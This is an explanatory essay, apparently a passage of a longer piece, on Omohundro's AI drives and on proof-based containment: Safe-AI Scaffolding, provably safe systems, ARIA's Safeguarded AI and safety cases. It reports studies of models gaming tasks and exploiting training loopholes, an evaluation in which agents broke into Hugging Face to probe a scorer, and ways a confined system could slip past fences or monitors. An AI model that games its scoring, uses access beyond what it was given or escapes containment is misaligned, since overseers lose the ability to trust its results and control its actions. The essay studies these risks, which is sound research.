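| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. For the creativity drive, the gap between the first and last rows matters more than either number. On many of the long tasks, the model found some route to a high score even though the evidence that it could do the task as intended was weak. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

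### Imitation, reward and wording

A model might develop specification gaming as a subgoal because its goal is a high score. But the behaviour could also come from the human text the model learned to imitate, from rewards during training or from the wording of the task.

Language models learn from many texts in which people miss a quota and fudge the figures, so a model that continues such a story in the usual way may fudge them too. The best evidence on this comes from four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. Gaming rose by between 32% and 170% in all four pairs, so the rate before this training was already between 37% (for the largest rise) and 76% (for the smallest) of the final rate. Reinforcement learning on reasoning can't explain the gaming that was already present, although earlier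 training of other kinds might.

The smallest rise was in a pair of OLMo models. Before its reinforcement learning, the first had already learned to copy written reasoning from two models trained by that method, so it may have picked up some of the tendency from them.

The increases in gaming are easier to attribute to reward. All the models had trained on maths and coding problems, and on average their gaming increased by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. This fits a habit, which would be strongest in situations like those where the model learned it. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't see the training records, so they can't tell how much of the gaming comes from specific tricks that training rewarded and how much from a general style of reasoning.

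Experiments that control the training show how such habits form. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed small loopholes in four test environments, and models learned to exploit them. In some cases their ordinary performance stayed the same or improved, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem. Some of the exploits also spread through further training or became harder to remove. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a typical sequence in which a model finds an exploit by chance, receives a reward and then uses it more and more. The model does not need to work out in advance that the exploit will help.

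If gaming were a subgoal that models reach by deliberate reasoning, more reasoning should produce more gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed more often at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at their highest or joint-highest rate with no reasoning, as one would expect if the behaviour were partly a reflex. The results suggest that gaming is a mixture of reflex and deliberate planning, with planning playing a larger part in some models and tasks than in others.

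The prompt's wording also affects how often models game a task. In one multiple-choice setting, the prompt specifies which wrong answer will earn the most points, so finding the exploit takes no creativity. When the researchers told the data-entry assistant to skip any task it couldn't do, gaming fell to 7% for Grok 4 and below 3% for every other model. An instruction not to record invalid sales brought gaming close to zero in the sales setting, though similar instructions did less in the coding settings.

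A behaviour can be a subgoal even if an instruction stops it, because the instruction may change what the model is trying to achieve. Similarly, a person who invents sales because they believe the boss only cares about the quota may stop once told otherwise. The wording results do show that a test of a drive has to avoid suggesting the behaviour, and that a high rate under one prompt is weak evidence of a high rate under another.

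### What a test for subgoals has to control

Some researchers have tried to look for instrumental goals directly. InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue such goals, and *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how readily AI agents do so. The main worry behind this work is that agents will resist shutdown or acquire resources that people need. Those behaviours belong to the self-protective and acquisition drives, so even a clear result would provide little evidence about the efficiency and creativity drives.

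A good control keeps everything the same except whether the behaviour helps the agent. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested an assistant that tells a user which emails to read. One email suggests replacing the email assistant itself, while the control email suggests replacing a different assistant, used for Slack, a workplace messaging service. If a model hid the first email 30% of the time and the second 25% of the time, only the 5-point difference would count as evidence that it acts to help itself. The comparison rules out a general dislike of sales pitches, but the model could still be imitating fictional assistants, which also tend to resent their replacements.

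In August 2026 METR reported that OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Knowing how a scorer works is useful only as a means to another goal, so this is one of the more plausible examples of a subgoal that nobody requested. But agents that have trained on thousands of scored tasks might investigate scorers out of habit. Like most real incidents, this one had no control condition, so we can't tell whether the agents would have investigated the scorer if the score hadn't mattered.

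For the efficiency drive, a cleaner experiment would give a model 100 problems of mixed difficulty and say nothing about economy. In one version, tokens saved on one problem would remain available for the others. In the other, each problem would have its own allowance, and unused tokens would expire. The prompt would state the rule in equally neutral words both times. The possible explanations then make different predictions about easy problems:

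| Explanation | Working when savings carry over | Working when savings expire |
|---|---|---|
| Ability only | Long | Long |
| Trained habit of brevity | Short | Short |
| Efficiency as a subgoal | Short | Long, or whatever length is most accurate |

A similar experiment could test creativity. The model would have a method that already works and could spend part of its budget looking for a better one. It would have one task left in some runs and 1,000 in others. If Omohundro is right, the model would search mainly when many tasks remain. If it searches equally often in both cases, it has a habit of exploring or of not exploring.

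## The Safe-AI Scaffolding strategy and the limits of proof

Omohundro's remedy for the drives starts by limiting what a system can do. Forbidding harmful acts one at a time leaves the underlying goal in place, as with the robot that robs people from just outside the ten-foot line. But any plan the robot could find needs hardware, time and energy, so a designer can limit these without having to predict the plan.

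Omohundro set out the Safe-AI Scaffolding strategy in talks in 2011 and in his 2012 chapter. People would first build AI systems with deliberate limits and prove mathematically that the systems stay within those limits. They would then use these systems to help design and verify less limited ones.

### Building the first system

Omohundro (2011), in *Design Principles for Safe AGI*, lists five properties that designers should prove about an early system:

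1. It runs only on specified hardware.
2. It uses only specified resources.
3. It shuts down reliably under specified conditions.
4. It improves itself only in specified ways.
5. Any computation it starts obeys the same limits.

Without the last property, a robot could escape the other limits by starting a second program that didn't have them. The 2012 chapter adds a fixed running time and a fixed energy budget.

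To prove such properties, designers need a formal model, which is an exact mathematical description of the hardware, the machine language, the operating system and the program's surroundings. Formal verification means proving that the program has a stated property when it runs in that model.

Suppose the chess robot has an energy budget of 1,000 units. Before each step, its program adds the energy the step will take to the total used so far, and allows the step only if the sum is at most 1,000. The total starts at zero, and no permitted step can take it over the budget, so the robot never uses more than 1,000 units, however long it runs and whatever it is trying to do. This proof covers every run, while even a million test runs would leave some doubt about the next one.

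The proof assumes that the model gives the correct energy use for each step. If a worn motor draws twice as much energy as the model specifies, the robot can use 2,000 units while its program counts 1,000.

Errors can also enter between one level of a system and the next. *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (Omohundro, 2013) recalls an attack that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in his Turing Award speech. A doctored compiler adds a back door when it compiles Unix, and copies its own alterations into any new version of the compiler. The source code of both programs can be provably correct, because the flaw exists only in the compiled versions. Omohundro concludes that designers need proofs at every level. They can start with the proof checker, which is short enough for people to check by hand.

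Physical machines fail at random too. A cosmic ray might flip a bit in the robot's memory, so designers can only prove an upper bound on the probability of a violation. They can lower this bound by duplicating parts. The Univac I, an early computer, did every calculation in two arithmetic units and compared the results. If each unit makes an error once in a million calculations, and the errors are independent, both fail on the same calculation only once in a trillion. But Omohundro warns that a system trying to break its constraints may push its hardware outside the conditions the designers assumed when they calculated the odds. If it overheats both units at once, for example, their errors are no longer independent.

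As a general fallback, the system switches itself off if any condition in its environment falls outside tight bounds.

### The wooden form under the arch

The limited systems are useful mainly for what people can build with them. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) compares them to the wooden forms that ancient builders used for stone arches. A finished arch is stable because its stones press against one another, but a half-built one falls down without support. The builders laid the stones on a wooden form and removed it once the arch could support itself.

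In the 2011 slides, the first system, *S*₁, runs on ordinary hardware. People use it to design hardware that is easier to model, and then to design *S*₂, which has fewer limits and stronger proofs. *S*₂ helps design *S*₃, and so on. Omohundro also wants *S*₁ to work on human values, a "social contract" for AI systems, and a "global immune system" that would protect against accidents and malicious machines.

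*S*₁ helps to choose the design of *S*₂, so a mistake in *S*₁ can become part of *S*₂. The comparison with an arch leaves out this difficulty, because a wooden form only holds the stones up while the builders decide where each one goes.

### What the limits do to efficiency and creativity

A limit on running time weakens the efficiency and creativity drives, because speeding up a routine or searching for a new method is usually worthwhile only over a long run. A robot that will soon stop has little reason to do either unless its goals concern what happens afterwards.

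An energy budget makes energy scarcer, which gives the robot more reason to save it, but it also caps what the savings can achieve. If winning a game takes one unit of energy, a budget of 1,000 units allows 1,000 wins. If no method can win a game with less than a tenth of a unit, the robot can never win more than 10,000 games.

A resource cap may allow much more than its designers expect. In Anthropic's test, Claude Mythos Preview made training code run 52 times faster, so a limit on computing time that seemed safe for the original code would have allowed 52 times as much training. This is a good reason to restrict self-improvement as well as resources, as Omohundro does.

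Because tight limits also prevent a system from responding creatively, Omohundro proposes a hybrid design as a compromise. The system searches for actions that score well on its utility function, but it also has preprogrammed actions that provably meet the safety constraints.

The chess robot might have 20 units of energy left when its planner generates a new plan for preparing for an opponent, which should take 15 units but could take 25. A checking program can't prove that the plan will take no more than 20, so the robot falls back on a stored opening that takes at most five. In this design, the designers' proof has to cover the checker and the stored actions but not the planner, so they can make the planner as inventive as they like.

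The design works only if the robot always has a safe action available. A chess robot can safely switch itself off between moves, but an autopilot can't do so in mid-air.

### Fences and desires

Designers could prove these limits for a system with any goal, but Omohundro thinks it is dangerous to confine a system that has an incentive to escape. Such a system has reason to look for differences between the formal model and the real machine. Omohundro cites an attack between two virtual machines, simulated computers that should be isolated even when they share hardware. Although the two were separate in the model, one extracted a secret key from the other by observing traces that the other's work left in the shared processor's instruction cache.

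Suppose one plan in a million gets through a gap in the fence. A robot that carries out 1,000 ordinary plans without looking for the gap has about a 0.1% chance of getting through by accident. A robot that searches ten million plans for a way out will find about ten that work, so the same fence gives much less protection against it. Creativity makes the problem worse because a more inventive robot examines more plans.

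Omohundro therefore wants systems that want to obey their constraints. But this desire isn't sufficient either, because the system may not be clever enough to find an action that complies, or it may understand the constraint differently from its designers. For instance, if it counts only the energy its own processor uses, it can exceed its energy limit by sending work to another machine. An outside proof guards against this misunderstanding because it uses the designers' model of the system. Omohundro recommends both the desire and the proof.

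This still requires designers to write a goal, which the fence was supposed to avoid, but the goal is much narrower. Designers can define a budget of 1,000 units far more exactly than they can define harm, and the robot's self-protective drives then give it a reason to preserve its desire to stay within the budget.

### How the risk adds up

Omohundro describes his aim as a high confidence of safety at each stage of development. That doesn't guarantee a high confidence of safety overall. If stage *i* has at most a probability *p*ᵢ of failing, then

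$$P(\text{at least one failure})\le p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n$$

If each of ten stages has at most a 1% chance of failure, the designers can guarantee only that the total risk is at most 10%, even if the failures are related. If the failures are independent and each has exactly a 1% chance, the total risk is about 9.6%.

| Stages | Maximum risk per stage | Guaranteed limit on total risk | Total risk if failures are independent |
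|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 100%, so no guarantee | 63.4% |

More stages allow smaller steps between systems, but each stage then has to be safer to keep the total risk the same. The formula also depends on the limit for each stage being correct. If *S*₁ has a faulty proof checker and every later system inherits it, all the later limits could be wrong.

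### Checking the work of untrusted machines

Omohundro returned to the strategy with the physicist Max Tegmark in *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023). They trace their approach partly to Omohundro's 2013 paper, but they no longer rely on the builder being safe. An AI can write the code and the proof, and people can check the proof without trusting the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro insist that the AI must not write the proof checker, and they want people to keep control of the specification, with AI help.

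The plan works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A checker for MetaMath, a language for formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to shorten the search by dividing a proof into parts. A proof with 40 yes-or-no choices has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, while splitting it into two separate proofs with 20 choices each reduces the total to about 2.1 million.

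Tegmark and Omohundro want "proof-carrying code", an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Each program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and secure hardware runs only programs with a valid proof. In their example, terrorists try to use AI to make and spread a virus. The design program won't produce the virus without a proof of safety, data centres won't run an uncertified program, and the attack also has to get past similar checks in the DNA synthesis machine and the drones.

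They expect the verified programs to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which are too messy to verify easily. Neural networks are good at learning, so they would discover the methods, which researchers would then extract and rewrite as code. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small success. An automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code for its method. His team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data.

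Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof can guarantee control. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of the assumptions has a proof. They conclude that, because computers have a finite number of states, a safety property with no proof must have some way of failing, which a powerful adversary might find.

This argument is sound for an exact model of a finite machine, because a complete search of its states would either prove the property or find a violation. But a memory of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than anyone could search. The argument shows why a proof is valuable, but a system might be safe even if nobody ever finds one.

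### World model, specification and verifier

A year later, 17 researchers, including Omohundro and Tegmark, named the general approach "guaranteed safe AI". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines it by three components. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

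The definition allows weaker guarantees than a full proof that the system always behaves safely, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes reliable as the verifier uses more computing power. The world model should use the worst case for anything uncertain. If the chess robot's motor draws between 8 and 12 units of energy, the model should use 12.

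Dalrymple and colleagues don't think testing alone is enough for powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Conditions can also change after testing. If a self-driving car completes a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Human drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

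The inference is also weaker than it sounds. A car that fails on average once in a million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Ruling out that failure rate with 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure.

Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A better understanding of engineering eventually reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieved this without proving that any bridge would never fall, so the comparison supports good models and safety margins more than proof.

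### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas so far is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed it, and it began in mid-2024. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the first of the programme's three original strands was called "Scaffolding", though it covered the language and software for writing models and checking proofs, not a series of AI systems.

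The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade people that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams would work on applications.

By November, Dalrymple had decided to cancel the machine-learning strand. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought commercial models would soon have most of the abilities the strand was meant to develop, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that £18 million moved from this work to the tools for modelling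 and proof.

ARIA also cancelled the second phase of its work on physical applications such as energy grids and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI and will end in late 2027.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight cybersecurity projects that are sharing £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. Their targets range from code on millions of Android devices to systems that contain AI agents. Work on systems with AI agents comes closest to Omohundro's original aim. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertises further awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a separate team using AI tools to attack each product. Teams work in eight-week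 sprints so they can keep adjusting their ambitions as AI improves, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

The programme's results are still modest. A team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built a library of mathematical models and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners. This work is useful preparation, but it isn't yet evidence that a verified AI system can run a supply chain safely.

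The best evidence for the cybersecurity work comes from an older American programme, HACMS, which used formally verified components on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers. The difficulty was always the human work the proofs required, and AI could help most with that.

### What machine-written proofs have changed

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro reported rapid progress in AI theorem proving. An OpenAI system proved 56.5% of a set of MetaMath theorems in 2020, and a Meta system reached 82.6% in 2022. In a later online discussion, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That forecast looks about right, since GPT-6 Astra has settled open Erdős problems with proofs that a computer can check.

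People are also producing far more code that needs checking. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, work that would have taken a person 2 to 17 weeks. She argues that our ability to verify software hasn't kept pace with our ability to write it.

Requiring a proof also makes one kind of specification gaming harder. A program can pass 100 tests by storing the 100 answers, but a proof must cover every possible input. Dalrymple therefore expects proof checkers to give AI developers a better training signal than tests do.

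The specification can still be wrong. Suppose it requires a sorting program to output a list in which no number is smaller than the one before it. A program that always outputs an empty list satisfies this, so the specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. An AI with a strong drive for efficiency might well find the empty-list program first, because it takes almost no computation.

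Ammann recognises this problem and writes that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore develops tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, so that they notice problems like the empty list before a machine exploits them.

### Proofs about models and machines in the world

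The most common objection to all these plans is that a proof covers only a model of the machine people need protection from. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) uses the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars as an example. Engineers verified that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

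Dickson thinks the gap is much larger for the threats that worry AI researchers most. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, he argues, someone would have to simulate its effects on the human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The person using a DNA machine would also need repeated physical inspections to know that it matched the machine in the proof and had no faulty parts or back doors.

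Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, raises a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He says that if researchers use a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what might go wrong. He also considers even a small neural network far too large for existing verification tools.

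A commenter replied to Dickson that the proposals were narrower than he suggested. For example, a DNA machine could have a proof that it can't make certain known pathogens, which wouldn't require simulating a human body. Omohundro replied that he wants people to design systems that can be verified, rather than try to verify arbitrary ones, and that his main concern is protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI.

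These replies work well for software, secure hardware and other systems that people build to a plan, but they help less against an inventive opponent. A list of known pathogens also forbids bad acts one at a time, and an AI that can design a new virus can get around it. The designers would have to forbid a much broader class of sequences, including many harmless ones, or return to the biological model that Dickson says they can't build.

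The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), raises the more distant worry that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. Omohundro thinks existing physics covers everything in ordinary human experience. Even if he is right, engineers can't calculate the behaviour of a whole machine from fundamental laws, so they rely on simplified models, which are a much more likely source of error in practice.

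### Specifying what people want

Human values are harder to specify than an energy budget. Omohundro's example is an AI that maximises the sum of everyone's utility. A million people with 100 units each have 100 million units, but 200 million people with one unit each have 200 million. The AI would choose the second world, in which everyone's life is barely worth living. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

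Scaffolding lets people postpone such questions. *S*₁ needs limits on its hardware, energy and running time, but people don't have to settle questions of moral philosophy before switching it on. They can then use it to simulate the results of different values and laws before they choose goals for more powerful systems.

People will still have to choose an account of human values at some point. *S*₁ could prove that *S*₂ follows a given account, but no proof can establish that the account is right. If *S*₁ helped to write it, people might find a subtle mistake hard to notice. ARIA is funding research on how groups of people with different preferences can agree on specifications and acceptable risks. This research may make the choice fairer and better informed, but a mathematical proof still couldn't settle it.

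### Competition from systems without proofs

A careful developer also has to compete with developers who skip the proofs. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit, verified software will outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also thinks a limited tool is easy to turn into an agent, because a user can ask it for the best next action, carry out the answer automatically, and repeat.

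Tegmark and Omohundro propose a global standard under which powerful hardware runs only code with a valid proof. Tegmark would also make it illegal to build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks) without at least a numerical limit on its risk, much as companies can't sell drugs without evidence of their safety. If every developer faced the same rule, careful developers would no longer be at a disadvantage.

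But the rule has to exist before the dangerous systems do, and ARIA's retreat from its gatekeeper plan is evidence that it won't exist in time. Omohundro expects the transition to be difficult. His design for a peaceful future requires every AI to operate within a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the greatest risk comes before that infrastructure exists. In 2013, he wrote that finding dangerous systems early seems to require pervasive surveillance, though he hoped technology could restrict it to precisely defined threats.

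Dickson adds that AI capable of solving the modelling problems may be too dangerous to use by the time it arrives. Progress since 2024 partly addresses this concern, because AI systems that people can still supervise now help with proofs, making verified software more practical than when Dickson wrote. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs, and his doubts about models of biology and human behaviour remain.

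### Safety cases

A developer who can't prove that a system is safe can still make a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's September 2026 proposal on safety cases for frontier training requires this kind of argument rather than full proof.

The two approaches overlap. Dalrymple and colleagues call for a "positive safety case" with numerical guarantees, which can rest on theory, experiments or both. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI, cites their work. It also cites a template for an "inability argument", in which a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack.

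The argument from inability gets weaker as models improve, and a developer then has to rely more on containment. Omohundro's first stage could help here, because developers could prove before a training run that the firewall blocks every connection outside an approved list, or that the computers stop when they reach a fixed budget. Nobody can prove at that point how the finished model will behave, because it doesn't exist yet.

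A safety case would combine these proofs with other evidence. Suppose containment depends on a verified firewall, a monitoring system and honest staff, and a failure in any one of them could let the model out. If their chances of serious failure are at most 0.01%, 1% and 0.5% respectively, the total risk is at most 1.51%. A perfect firewall would reduce this only to 1.5%, so the developer should improve the monitoring first. If the monitor instead acts as a backup that stops the model when the firewall fails, the risk from those two parts could be far lower, provided the same trick doesn't defeat both.

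A safety case can include evidence about people, institutions and real machines that formal models leave out. It is also easier to get wrong, because a reviewer has to judge whether the evidence is good and the argument is complete, while a proof checker only follows rules. Developers have a commercial interest in a favourable judgement, so a safety case needs reviewers who are free to reject it.
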